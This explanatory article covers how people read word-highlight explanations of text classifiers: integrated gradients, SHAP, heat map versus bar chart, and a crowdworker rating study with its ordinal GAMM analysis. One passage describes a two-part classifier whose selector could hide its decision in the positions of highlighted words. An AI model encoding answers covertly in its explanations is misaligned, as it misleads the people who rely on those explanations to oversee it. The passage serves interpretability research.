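# Do Highlighted Words Show People What a Text Classifier Relies On? User Studies, Display Formats and Attention Checks

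## What a word highlight tells the reader and how a study can check that it was understood

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to a category, for example a review to "positive" or "negative". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers why it classified a particular review as positive. Developers therefore often add an explanation to the decision. A very common kind colours each word according to its saliency score, here a number from 0 to 1 for how much influence the explanation assigns to the word. A stronger colour means a higher score.

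Much research on these explanations deals with how to compute good scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied how people interpret those scores. They showed coloured sentences to crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online, and found that irrelevant features such as a word's length changed how important it seemed. This is surprising because colouring the important words seems about as simple as an explanation can be.

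### One number per word

Take the review "Cold soup but wonderful staff", and suppose that a classifier labels it positive. Suppose also that an explanation assigns 0.6 to "Cold", 0 to "soup", 0.3 to "but", 0.9 to "wonderful" and 0.3 to "staff" (all invented numbers). A heat map colours the background of each word. In this sketch the shading under a word stands for the colour behind it:

```
Cold   soup   but   wonderful   staff
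▒▒▒▒          ░░░   ▓▓▓▓▓▓▓▓▓   ░░░░░
```

A bar chart puts the same five scores in an area of their own, away from the text:

```
           0        1
Cold       ██████
soup
but        ███
wonderful  █████████
staff      ███
```

Both displays contain the same information, but the heat map gives "staff" a larger patch of colour than "but" only because "staff" has more letters. Their bars are equally long. Neither display shows which way a word pushed the decision. "Cold" probably pushed it towards "negative", but a score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 shows only that the word mattered.

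Schuff and colleagues define an explanation method, in general terms, as a function from a text to a list of scores:

$$E_f : \Sigma^n \to \mathbb{R}^n$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\Sigma$ is the set of possible words and $n$ is the number of words in the text, so the output is $n$ scores, one per word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which can also be pieces of words or punctuation marks, so a full stop gets its own score. Richer formats score pairs of words or pairs of phrases, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one score per token as the most common form of highlighting.

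Integrated gradients is one widely used way to get the numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the fact that a network represents each word as a list of numerical coordinates, which makes the whole text a point $x$ in a space with many dimensions. They compare it with a baseline $x'$, for text usually the point where all coordinates are zero. The calculation follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and measures along the way how fast the classifier's output $F$ changes with each coordinate. Coordinate $i$ receives

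$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Each word's number is the sum of the values for its coordinates. The numbers for all the words add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the review and the output for the blank baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from game theory, where the problem is how to divide a payout fairly among players. For text, as Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, explains, the words are the players and the probability of a class is the payout. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the words in the set $S$ are known, word $i$ receives

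$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words. This is the word's average effect over all the orders in which one could reveal the words. Take the two-word review "not good", and let the probability of "positive" be 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". If "good" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.4; if it comes after "not", it lowers it by 0.3. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.05. The value for "not" is the average of −0.1 and −0.8, which is −0.45. Together they make −0.4, exactly the step from 0.5 to 0.1.

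The two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, whereas averaging over orders credits half to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets certain formal requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to later counterexamples and offer four alternative sets of requirements. A reader can't see any of this in a coloured sentence. Both methods also produce negative numbers, which someone has to rescale to fit a single-colour scale from 0 to 1.

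### Faithfulness, comprehension and anticipation

A highlight can "work" in at least three senses. Its scores can be faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what the model used. Readers can understand what the display shows. The display can also help readers predict what the model will do with other texts.

Faithfulness depends on how the scores relate to the model, not on how readers interpret them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a set of claims that can be tested by erasing words. Erasing the top-scoring words should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-scoring ones should not. They argue against asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Scores can be badly unfaithful. In experiments with image classifiers, *Feature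 salience* (2026) reports that the methods it tested gave high importance to watermarks whether or not the watermarks had been informative about the correct class during training. The scores seemed to follow what was visually conspicuous.

A reader can understand a heat map correctly whether or not its scores are accurate. Someone who reports that "wonderful" mattered most and "soup" least in the soup review has understood its heat map. If the five scores were replaced with rolls of a die, the same person could read the new colours just as correctly, even though they would show nothing about the classifier.

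Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a case of the reverse failure, in which scores are faithful but readers misunderstand them. Some classifiers have two parts: a selector picks out a few words, and a predictor decides from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful highlight in the usual sense, because nothing else reached the predictor. Yet the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the pattern of the highlight, say by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. A reader would naturally assume that the meaning of the words mattered. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to recover the decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On news texts with four topics, where guessing gives 25%, they succeeded in 35% to 42% of cases, depending on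 the system. As they acknowledge, that does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the method prevents it.

Readers may form wrong expectations even when the scores are faithful and they read them correctly. In "not good", the word "good" has a SHAP value of 0.05, so a heat map would leave it almost white. A reader could correctly conclude that the explanation assigns "good" hardly any influence, and then expect that deleting it would change little. But deleting it would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.4. One number per word cannot show that the effect of "good" depends on "not".

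Real readers make such inferences. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. From the SHAP values, the participants could generally identify the most influential features and tell whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four of them also took a negative contribution as a sign of which way the applicant should change that feature, which a SHAP value does not show. The study was small and used tables of figures instead of text, but the error does not depend on the format, and a test of whether participants could read the ranking would have missed it.

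The usefulness of a highlight is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation is coloured, and they would make better decisions as a result, even though the colours would not show what the classifier relied on.

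### Why no importance rating is the correct one

The most direct way to measure comprehension is to ask. Schuff and colleagues had participants rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word was to the model, but such ratings have no clear right answer. The word "Cold", for example, had a score of 0.6. Stretching the 0 to 1 scale evenly over the 1 to 7 scale gives 4.6, which is not an available answer, and nobody told the participants to stretch it evenly. One participant explained a rating of 3 by counting four levels of colour in the sentence and finding that the word was the third darkest. That rule is unusual but hardly a mistake. Another person might save the 7 for the darkest red in the whole experiment, or never use the ends of the scale.

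Schuff and colleagues test whether anything besides a word's score affects the rating readers give it, which doesn't require knowing the correct rating. A word with a score of 0.6 should get the same rating whether it is short or long. If long words systematically get higher ratings than short words with equal scores, then word length is affecting how readers interpret the highlights.

This approach detects what influences readers' ratings, but someone still has to judge whether an influence is a fault. That is easy for word length. It is less clear for a word's saliency rank, its place among the scores in its sentence, because a reader who compares a word with its neighbours may be doing something sensible. The approach also cannot detect a misreading that depends on the score alone. If every reader took a dark colour to mean "this word is positive" instead of "this word mattered", their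 ratings could still rise with the scores and depend on nothing else.

Another solution is to build a task with a known answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had made up both the curves and the decisions. Each curve contained a stretch with either a peak or a valley, which determined its class, and a heat map marked where to look. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

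Even when the heat map marked exactly the right stretch, average accuracy was only 69%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some participants did very well, while others stayed close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could name the pattern that separated the classes, and some participants in the study predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. The highlights were correct by construction, so unfaithful scores can't explain these failures. Random wiggles in the curves may explain some of the shortfall, because they sometimes hid the peak or valley. When the highlighted region overlapped the right stretch by only 70%, accuracy fell to 54%.

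A design like this gives a clear standard of success, but only in an artificial setting where the researchers know the rule. With a real text classifier, the nearest equivalent is a prediction test, in which participants guess the model's output for new texts and the researchers compare the guesses with its actual output. This test measures how well participants predict the model, so a low score does not show whether they misread the colours or read them correctly and found them unhelpful.

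### Three suspected sources of misreading

Schuff and colleagues suspected three reasons why a reader might misinterpret the highlights, and they used these to list other factors that could affect the rating.

Readers may project their own reasoning onto the model. A highlight marks a word without giving a reason, so readers have to supply one themselves. In a study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), one participant asked for a short note beside the highlights on why they were relevant. Readers also highlight text themselves to summarise it, memorise it or flag something odd, and they may assume that the model had a similar purpose. A strongly coloured full stop can therefore seem less important than its score indicates, because a full stop would not matter to a person judging a review. One participant in the same study gave a red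 full stop a 3 and wrote that it was unclear why it should be important. If readers project their reasoning more generally, they should give emotionally charged words such as "wonderful" higher ratings than neutral words with the same score.

Visual perception may also affect how people read a heat map. A longer word has a larger patch of colour, as with "staff" and "but". The heat map also has no fixed reference for the strongest possible red, so the reader has to judge each shade against the others in view. A bar chart avoids the first problem by giving every word a bar of the same width, and it eases the second by marking 0 and 1. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later added the colours of adjacent words to the possible influences, and Schuff's dissertation treats these as a separate, fourth source.

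Readers' ratings may also change with practice. Someone who has seen only two coloured sentences does not know how dark the red can get and may hold back the highest ratings. After a hundred sentences, they might rate the same shade differently. Outside the laboratory, a person who checks a classifier by looking at five explanations could likewise form a different impression from someone who looks at two hundred. The researchers left out a training phase so that any such change would show up in the ratings.

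A study can record the ratings and the properties of the words, but it can't directly observe what influenced the ratings, and some properties fit more than one explanation. For example, capitals could affect a word's rating because they make it larger on the screen, or because readers associate them with shouting and may expect the model to give weight to that.

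## The English review study: sentences, display and rating question

Schuff and colleagues first tested these suspicions on English reviews. They recruited 50 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They coloured the words at random, without using an AI, but presented the colours as an AI's explanation for judging a review positive or negative. Each participant rated one word in each of 150 sentences, which produced 7,500 ratings.

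### The rating screen

One screen shows the sentence "Great Service , Thanks Don ." with each word and punctuation mark highlighted in red of varying intensity. Participants answer the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word "Don" was to the model?" by choosing one of seven buttons, from "not important at all" to "very important", and can add a comment in a box below the buttons. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

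The scale starts at nothing and has no negative side, which suits scores without a direction. Asking only one question about each word keeps the task short, but the researchers can't check the answer against a differently worded question.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem because it asks what the participant thinks about the model, which isn't quite the same as what the colour means. One participant gave a 7 in the sentence "Great Place !" and cited the instructions, which said that a redder word had more influence. The participant who gave a red full stop a 3 had also noticed the colour, but based the rating on their own doubts. So a rating that seems too low can come from someone who misjudged the colour or from someone who saw it correctly but didn't believe it. A question such as "How important was this word according to the colours?" would have distinguished these cases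 better, but it would also have told participants to ignore their own opinion, and the researchers wanted to know whether opinion affects the ratings.

Participants could give such reasons only in the optional comment box, so the comments can't be used to estimate how common each reason was. Requiring an explanation each time would have slowed everyone down and might have changed the ratings. In his dissertation, Schuff warns that asking people to think aloud can affect how they spend their mental effort. He also cites a study by Sullivan and colleagues in which a seemingly minor interface feature, whether participants could mark several words at once, greatly changed which words they marked as relevant.

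### From score to colour

The display converts each score into a colour using the HSV system, which describes a colour by its hue, its saturation and its value, meaning brightness. Schuff and colleagues fixed the hue at 0°, which is red, and the value at its maximum, and they set the saturation equal to the score $s$. Screens mix red, green and blue light in amounts from 0 to 255, so a score of $s$ comes out as

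$$(R, G, B) = \bigl(255,\; 255(1-s),\; 255(1-s)\bigr).$$

The red light is always fully on, and a higher score removes more of the green and blue.

| Score | Red | Green and blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 255 | white |
| 0.02 | 255 | 250 | almost white |
| 0.25 | 255 | 191 | light pink |
| 0.5 | 255 | 128 | strong pink |
| 1 | 255 | 0 | pure red |

The steps from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9 may not look the same size to readers, so uneven ratings along the scale are not necessarily a misreading. The researchers' statistical model, an ordinal GAMM, allows for this by fitting a curve to the scores instead of a straight line.

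The lowest scores produce colour too faint to see. One participant rated the full stop in "Would do business with them again ." as 1 because they saw no colour on it. It almost certainly had some, since a score drawn at random between 0 and 1 is practically never exactly 0. Schuff and colleagues observed that participants seemed to treat "very light" and "none" as different categories, although the scores contain no such boundary. This makes it hard to use the display to show that a word had a small influence rather than none.

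The size of the coloured patch depends on the font. Schuff and colleagues used a monospaced one, in which every character is equally wide, and kept the spaces between words fixed. If a character is $w$ wide and its background $h$ high, a word of $n$ characters has a coloured area of

$$A = n\,w\,h .$$

Suppose that "do" and "business" in the sentence above both have a score of 0.5. The shade behind them is identical:

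```
Would  do  business  with  them  again  .
       ▒▒  ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒
```

For the same score, "business" gets four times as much red as "do", because its eight letters cover an area of $8wh$ and the two letters of "do" cover $2wh$. In an ordinary font, the area would match the number of letters less closely. "Will" is narrower than "whom", though both have four letters, and some fonts merge neighbouring letters such as "f" and "i" into a single shape.

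Because the coloured area always grows with the number of letters, the ratings can't show which of the two influences readers. If long words receive higher ratings, the reason may be the larger coloured patch, or participants may feel that long words carry more meaning. Separating these explanations requires a display that marks the same area for every word, which is one reason the researchers later tried bar charts.

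There is some independent evidence that a word's length can interfere with reading a value from it. Word clouds and map labels often use letter size to show a quantity. In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied how well people compare such sizes. They found that word length and the height of particular letters, such as "b" against "o", could influence the comparisons, though less than conventional wisdom might suggest. A similar effect on heat maps is plausible but uncertain, because people may confuse a long word with a large one more easily than with a red one.

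Readers can draw conclusions about how a model works from the gaps between words, even when the lack of colour there is just a layout decision. One participant, shown the sentence "Listened to my problem and took care of it .", remarked that "it" means nothing outside the phrase "care of it", but concluded from the uncoloured gaps that the AI must be judging "it" by itself.

### Choosing the sentences

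The sentences come from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web texts with every word annotated for grammar, which let the researchers test whether a word's grammatical role affects its rating. The collection also includes newsgroup posts, but the researchers used only reviews because a system that sorts reviews into positive and negative is plausible.

They then removed sentences containing forms such as "it's", which the treebank divides into two units, because showing the units as separately coloured words would have broken the normal spelling. They also removed sentences in which a word occurs more than once, because a question about a repeated "the", for example, could have referred to either place. Finally, they removed sentences more than one standard deviation above the average length, which set the limit at 11 tokens, and drew 150 at random from the rest.

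The remaining texts are short and often fragmentary, from the single word "best" to the ten tokens of "Listened to my problem and took care of it ." People can read such texts quickly, so one person can rate many. But the study provides little evidence about heat maps over whole reviews, where a reader faces a hundred coloured words and has to choose where to look. The rule about divided words probably also removed "don't" and "wasn't", which are common in complaints and matter a great deal for sentiment.

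Every participant saw the same 150 sentences, but in a different random order. With a fixed order, the last sentences might happen to contain more emotional words, and a rise in the ratings towards the end could be due to those words rather than the participants' growing experience.

### Why the scores were random

Schuff and colleagues gave each token a random score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Random scores make it possible to separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself. A reasonable explanation of a real sentiment classifier would usually colour "amazing" dark and "was" light. If participants then rated "amazing" as important, the researchers could not tell whether they were responding to the colour or to the word. With random scores, both words are equally likely to be dark. In "Room was amazing .", each of the four tokens has a one in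 four chance of being the darkest, and the full stop is darker than "amazing" half the time.

Random scores also cover the whole range evenly, but real scores may not. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* later used SHAP values, the largest of which was only 0.405, and had to scale them all up to reach full red.

Schuff and colleagues gave another argument for scores that "do not make sense". An explanation should reflect the model's reasoning, which may itself make no sense. If a classifier relies on full stops, its explanation should highlight them, and the person checking it has to be able to take those highlights seriously.

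The researchers drew new scores, and therefore new colours, for every participant. This produced 7,500 coloured sentences, each rated by one person, instead of the 150 there would have been if all 50 participants had seen the same colours. The variety was useful because the aim was to learn how ratings in general depend on the score, the word and the sentence. Annotation projects typically have many people label the same item so that their average is accurate. The drawback of redrawing the scores is that the researchers can't simply check whether two people agree about the same display, so they have to rely on the statistical model to separate personal rating habits from the other influences.

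Although the saliency scores are random, a word's saliency rank depends on both its own score and the scores of the other words in the sentence. In a sentence of four tokens, a word with a score of 0.9 is the darkest with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, since the three others all have to score lower. In a sentence of ten tokens, the probability is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Rank is therefore related to both score and sentence length in the data.

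A more serious problem is that participants saw a model that made little sense. "Amazing" could be bright red in one review and white in the next, with no pattern to discover. One participant, who saw the one-word review "best" in a light colour, wrote that the only word in a text ought to be important, but gave it a 2 because of the pale shade. SHAP would give the only word the whole difference between the output for the text and the output for an empty text, which for "best" should be large in any decent sentiment classifier. Such displays might lead some people to follow the colours mechanically and others to rely on their own judgement. It isn't clear which reaction would dominate, so the results for random scores could overstate or understate the influence of irrelevant features. Schuff and colleagues later repeated the test with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier.

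### One word per sentence and no practice round

The researchers decided against asking for a rating of every word in a sentence because earlier answers might have affected later ones. Someone who has just given "Best" a 6 may choose a rating for "Electrician" that fits the first answer, regardless of how "Electrician" is coloured. Rating every word would also have taken more time per sentence. If the sentences averaged five tokens, 150 ratings would have covered only 30 complete sentences per person. Dividing the sentences among the participants would have made up for this but complicated the statistical analysis.

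Participants asked about one word can still compare it with the others. In "Best Electrician in Florence", one participant gave "Best" a 2 and explained that the other words had deeper shades of red. Nobody rated two words in the same display, so the study doesn't directly test whether people would rank the words of a sentence correctly, which is perhaps the most natural thing to want from a heat map. The question also draws attention to a randomly chosen word, often "in" or a comma, whereas someone using a heat map for their own purposes would probably look at the darkest words first.

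The study had no practice round, because one might have hidden changes in the ratings over time. The participant who wondered about "it" added, "Now I understand the range of red colors better", so at least one person was still learning the scale while giving ratings that counted. Nobody received feedback, since there was no correct answer. "Learning" in this study therefore means growing familiarity with the display. Sentence order alone isn't enough to distinguish this from boredom or from a gradual change in what participants meant by a 5.

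People answering a long series of similar questions may start clicking without reading. To catch this, Schuff and colleagues hid three trap sentences in the last two thirds of the series and replaced the one worker who failed all three. Before the analysis, they also removed 50 ratings that had taken a minute or longer and 8 ratings of words with 20 or more characters, which left 7,442 ratings.

### Questions the ratings cannot answer

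The experiment had no condition without highlights, so the ratings can't show how much the colours corrected people's assumptions. For example, at an equal score of 0.5, participants might give "amazing" an average of 5 and "was" an average of 4 (invented numbers), which would mean that the word itself affected the rating. If participants who saw the same sentences in plain black text had given 6 and 2, the colours would have reduced the difference from 4 points to 1. If they had also given 5 and 4, the colours would not have changed the difference.

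The model was invented, so it also had no behaviour to compare with participants' beliefs. The rating screen showed no positive or negative decision, and participants never had to guess one.

The task was artificial, because participants rated isolated words for a model they would never use, and mistakes had no consequences. Schuff's dissertation cautions that findings from simplified tasks do not always carry over to real work with an AI system and can even contradict what happens there. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, which reuses the same question and red colouring, describes its study as only a "proof of existence", showing that something other than a word's score can influence lay readers in one plausible and common setting. The review study is limited in the same way, because it used one language and one task for the imagined AI. Schuff and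 colleagues therefore repeated it with German sentences and an AI that supposedly checked facts.

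## The English review study: statistical model and results

Random colours make it hard to compare ratings directly. Testing whether word length matters would require a short and a long word with the same colour, in similar sentences, rated by the same person, and the data contain hardly any such pairs. Schuff and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all 7,442 ratings to estimate the influence of each factor while holding the others constant. They used an ordinal GAMM, which Divjak and Baayen (2017) had presented in *Ordinal GAMMs* as a new way to study human ratings.

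The model contains eight numeric factors and two categorical ones. The numeric factors are a word's saliency score, saliency rank, length, frequency in a large text collection, position in the sentence and sentiment polarity (a dictionary value from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive), as well as the sentence's length and the display index. The categorical factors are capitalization and grammatical relation.

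### Building the model

The simplest starting point is a linear model. With only two factors, the saliency score $s$ and the number of letters $\ell$, it would be

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 \ell + \varepsilon ,$$

where $y$ is the rating and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose that the three coefficients are 1, 5 and 0.1 (invented numbers). A word with a score of 0.6 then gets an expected rating of 4.4 if it has four letters and 4.9 if it has nine. A value of $\beta_2$ clearly different from 0 would mean that word length affects ratings even when the colour stays the same.

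This model treats all ratings as independent, but each participant gave about 150 of them. Some people choose high numbers throughout, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. A mixed model gives each participant $p$ two personal adjustments:

$$y = \beta_0 + u_p + (\beta_1 + v_p)\,s + \beta_2 \ell + \varepsilon .$$

The random intercept $u_p$ raises or lowers all of a person's ratings. The random slope $v_p$ makes that person's ratings rise more or less steeply with the colour. Both are called random because the model treats the 50 participants as a sample from a larger population. It pulls unusual values towards the average unless the person's ratings strongly support them. Schuff and colleagues also gave each of the 150 sentences an intercept and a slope, in case some sentences received high ratings for reasons outside the ten factors.

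Another problem is that ratings are ordered categories and not measurements. The difference between a 2 and a 3 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) points out, even though subtraction gives 1 in both cases. An ordinal model assumes a continuous latent scale of felt importance behind the seven buttons. Six cut points divide this scale into seven intervals, one per rating. In the notation of *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023), a participant gives the rating $k$ when the latent value $S$ satisfies

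$$\theta_{k-1} < S < \theta_k ,$$

with $\theta_0 = -\infty$ and $\theta_7 = +\infty$. The software estimates the cut points from the data, so the intervals can have different widths.

Straight lines are also too rigid. If ratings rise with word length at first and fall later, the best straight line might be almost flat and hide both trends. An additive model replaces each term such as $\beta_2 \ell$ with a smooth curve $f(\ell)$ built from simpler curves. The fitting procedure penalises bends, so a curve bends only where the data justify it. The curve's effective degrees of freedom measure its complexity. A value of about 0 means a flat line and so no effect, about 1 means a straight slope, and higher values mean more bends. The penalty can also flatten a straight slope somewhat, which is why values such as 0.92 occur.

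Finally, two factors may depend on each other. Long words might attract higher ratings only when they are dark, for example. The model therefore includes an interaction for each of the 28 pairs of numerical factors, in the form of a smooth surface over both. Together, these parts give the expected latent value

$$\eta = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + c + g + u_p + v_p s + u_q + v_q s ,$$

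where $c$ and $g$ are constants for the word's capitalization and grammatical relation, and $q$ stands for the sentence.

### From the latent scale to the seven buttons

The six estimated cut points are −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22:

```
rating    1   |   2   |   3   |   4   |   5   |   6   |   7
             -1     1.31    3.29    5.15     7.1    9.22
```

The five inner intervals are 1.86 to 2.31 latent units wide, so participants used the middle of the scale fairly evenly. One step in the ratings corresponds to roughly 2 latent units.

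Turning an expected latent value into probabilities also requires knowing the distribution of the noise. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, ordinal models of this family conventionally assume a normal distribution. The software in this study most likely used a logistic one instead. Schuff and colleagues fitted their model with mgcv, a package for the statistics language R, but didn't name the setting they used for ordered ratings. Wood's *ocat*, the manual page for mgcv's ordered-category setting, describes a latent variable with a logistic distribution and a first cut point fixed at −1, which is exactly the study's first cut point. The study used mgcv version 1.8-38. Wood's page covers a later version, 1.9-4, and RDocumentation's *ocat* page for an earlier one, 1.8-8, describes the same distribution.

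With logistic noise, the probability of a rating above $k$ is

$$P(\text{rating} > k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\theta_k - \eta}} .$$

A rating of 6 or 7 requires a latent value above 7.1. If the expected value is 5.3, the probability is $1/(1+e^{1.8})$, or about 14%. If it is 5.9, the probability is $1/(1+e^{1.2})$, or about 23%. The same formula gives the probability of every rating:

| Rating | $\eta = 0$ | $\eta = 5.3$ | $\eta = 5.9$ | $\eta = 10$ |
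|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 52% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 4 | 3% | 34% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 7 | 0% | 2% | 3% | 69% |
| Average rating | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The step from 5.3 to 5.9 is typical of the distortions in this study. It makes a high rating noticeably more likely but raises the average by only 0.3 points. The ratings in each column also spread over several buttons, because the logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units, almost the width of one rating. Even a person with average habits would often rate two displays differently when the model treats them as equivalent.

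### Ratings mostly followed the colour

Six of the ten factors had a statistically significant effect. The table lists effective degrees of freedom for the eight factors modelled as curves and ordinary degrees of freedom for the two categorical factors. The F value measures the strength of the evidence against the assumption that a factor has no effect, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme under that assumption.

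| Factor | Degrees of freedom | F | p | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | 12.10 | 728.9 | < 0.0001 | rise with the score, except near 1 |
| Saliency rank | 0.96 | 4.44 | < 0.0001 | fall from the darkest word to the palest |
| Word length | 2.54 | 4.18 | < 0.0001 | rise to about eight letters, then fall |
| Display index | 1.09 | 2.09 | 0.0001 | rise during the experiment |
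| Sentence length | 0.92 | 1.75 | 0.0001 | fall in longer sentences |
| Sentiment polarity | 2.13 | 1.62 | 0.0065 | higher for emotional words |
| Capitalization | 2 | 1.84 | 0.16 | no clear effect |
| Grammatical relation | 35 | 1.17 | 0.24 | no clear effect |
| Word frequency | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | no clear effect |
| Word position | 0.0005 | 0.0000 | 0.79 | no clear effect |

The F and p values measure how strong the evidence for an effect is, but not how large the effect is. Schuff and colleagues' partial effect plots show the size, with a curve for each factor while everything else stays the same. The curve for the saliency score starts at about 0 on the latent scale and climbs past 10. The curves for the other five significant factors all lie between about 5.2 and 6.2. Each plot has its own vertical scale, so the word-length curve looks as large as the saliency curve, although it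 covers less than a tenth of the range.

The first and last columns of the table of probabilities therefore roughly describe the palest and darkest words, with average ratings of 2.0 and 6.6. Participants clearly understood that a stronger red meant a more important word. If 10 units correspond to the whole range of scores from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.6 units has about the same effect as raising a score from 0.50 to 0.56. On the screen, that would lower the green and blue light from 128 to 112, making the pink slightly stronger. This is only an average because the colour curve isn't straight.

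Small distortions can add up, however. Four distortions of half a unit each in the same direction would total 2 units, or about one rating step. The comparison also depends on the random scores, which covered the full range from white to red. In a real heat map where most words have similar pale shades, colour differences would be smaller, so the same distortions would matter more.

The colour curve stops rising steadily for scores around 1, and Schuff and colleagues offer no explanation. The change may not mean much, because a curve with 12 effective degrees of freedom is flexible enough to follow small irregularities, and at the end of the range it has data on only one side.

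Comments on very light words also show how participants reasoned. One person gave the pale surname in "David Bundren is the Tire GooRoo ." a 1 and wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name". The rating fits the colour, but the comment goes beyond what the display shows by describing the AI as an inattentive reader.

### Saliency rank and display index

The researchers assigned the colours and the order of the sentences at random, so differences linked to a word's rank or to the display index are unlikely to be caused by the words themselves. The evidence for these two effects is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effects of word length, sentence length and sentiment, which are properties of the text.

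For saliency rank, the model uses a word's rank among the scores in its sentence, divided by the sentence's length. In a four-token sentence, the darkest word gets 0.25 and the palest gets 1. Without this division, the lowest ranks would occur only in long sentences, making the effects of rank and sentence length hard to separate. The correction is imperfect because the only word in a one-word review gets a 1, even though it is also the darkest.

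Words with a paler rank received lower ratings than words with the same score and a darker rank. Schuff and colleagues conclude that readers judge colours relative to each other rather than against a fixed reference point. Participants' comments support this conclusion. One participant compared "Best" with the deeper reds around it, and another counted the levels of colour in the sentence.

This comparison may affect how participants see the shade or how they reason about it, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. A pink word may look paler beside a red one, or a reader may see the shade accurately and then decide that the word can't be very important if three others are darker. The two comments describe deliberate comparison, but people can only report what they notice. A test in which participants match the word's shade to a colour chart, without judging its importance, could separate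 the two explanations.

Ratings also rose almost linearly over the experiment (1.09 effective degrees of freedom) and were still rising at the 150th sentence. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants were cautious at first and left room at the top of the scale in case stronger colours followed. The participant who wrote that they now understood the range of reds better may be an example of this.

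The straight line fits that explanation poorly. If sentences average five tokens, a participant sees 50 coloured tokens in the first ten sentences, and the highest of 50 random scores averages about 0.98, which is almost the strongest possible red. If people were only waiting to find out how dark the colours get, the ratings should have risen quickly and then levelled off. They may have needed much longer to trust their impression of the range, or the rise may have another cause.

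The interaction between saliency score and display index is significant (F = 2.11, p = 0.0001), so the relation between colour and rating changed during the experiment. This is only a partial check on the explanation by caution, because the test does not show how the relation changed. If caution is the explanation, ratings of dark words should have risen most, since those are the ratings that participants held back. A general drift towards higher numbers would have raised the ratings of pale words too.

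### Word length and sentence length

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the coloured area, which grows with every letter. The fall is a problem for this explanation, because a twelve-letter word has 50% more coloured area than an eight-letter word and should seem more important.

To explain the fall, the researchers looked at the interactions. Word length interacts with saliency score (F = 2.27, p = 0.0001), display index (F = 0.66, p = 0.0026) and word frequency (F = 6.55, p < 0.0001). The drop for very long words grew over roughly the first 55 sentences and then shrank. They attribute the later shrinking to the general rise in ratings but don't explain the earlier growth. Very long words are also rare in short reviews, so the right-hand part of the curve is based on fewer ratings than the left.

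The rise may also have occurred because participants gave the shortest tokens low ratings for seeming meaningless, not for having small patches of colour. These tokens include punctuation marks, and many of the short words are ones like "in" and "of". The model accounts for word frequency and grammatical relation, with punctuation as its own category, which should remove part of this influence. But because punctuation is nearly always short, the model cannot easily separate the effect of being short from the effect of being punctuation. Refitting the model without punctuation would show how much of the rise remains.

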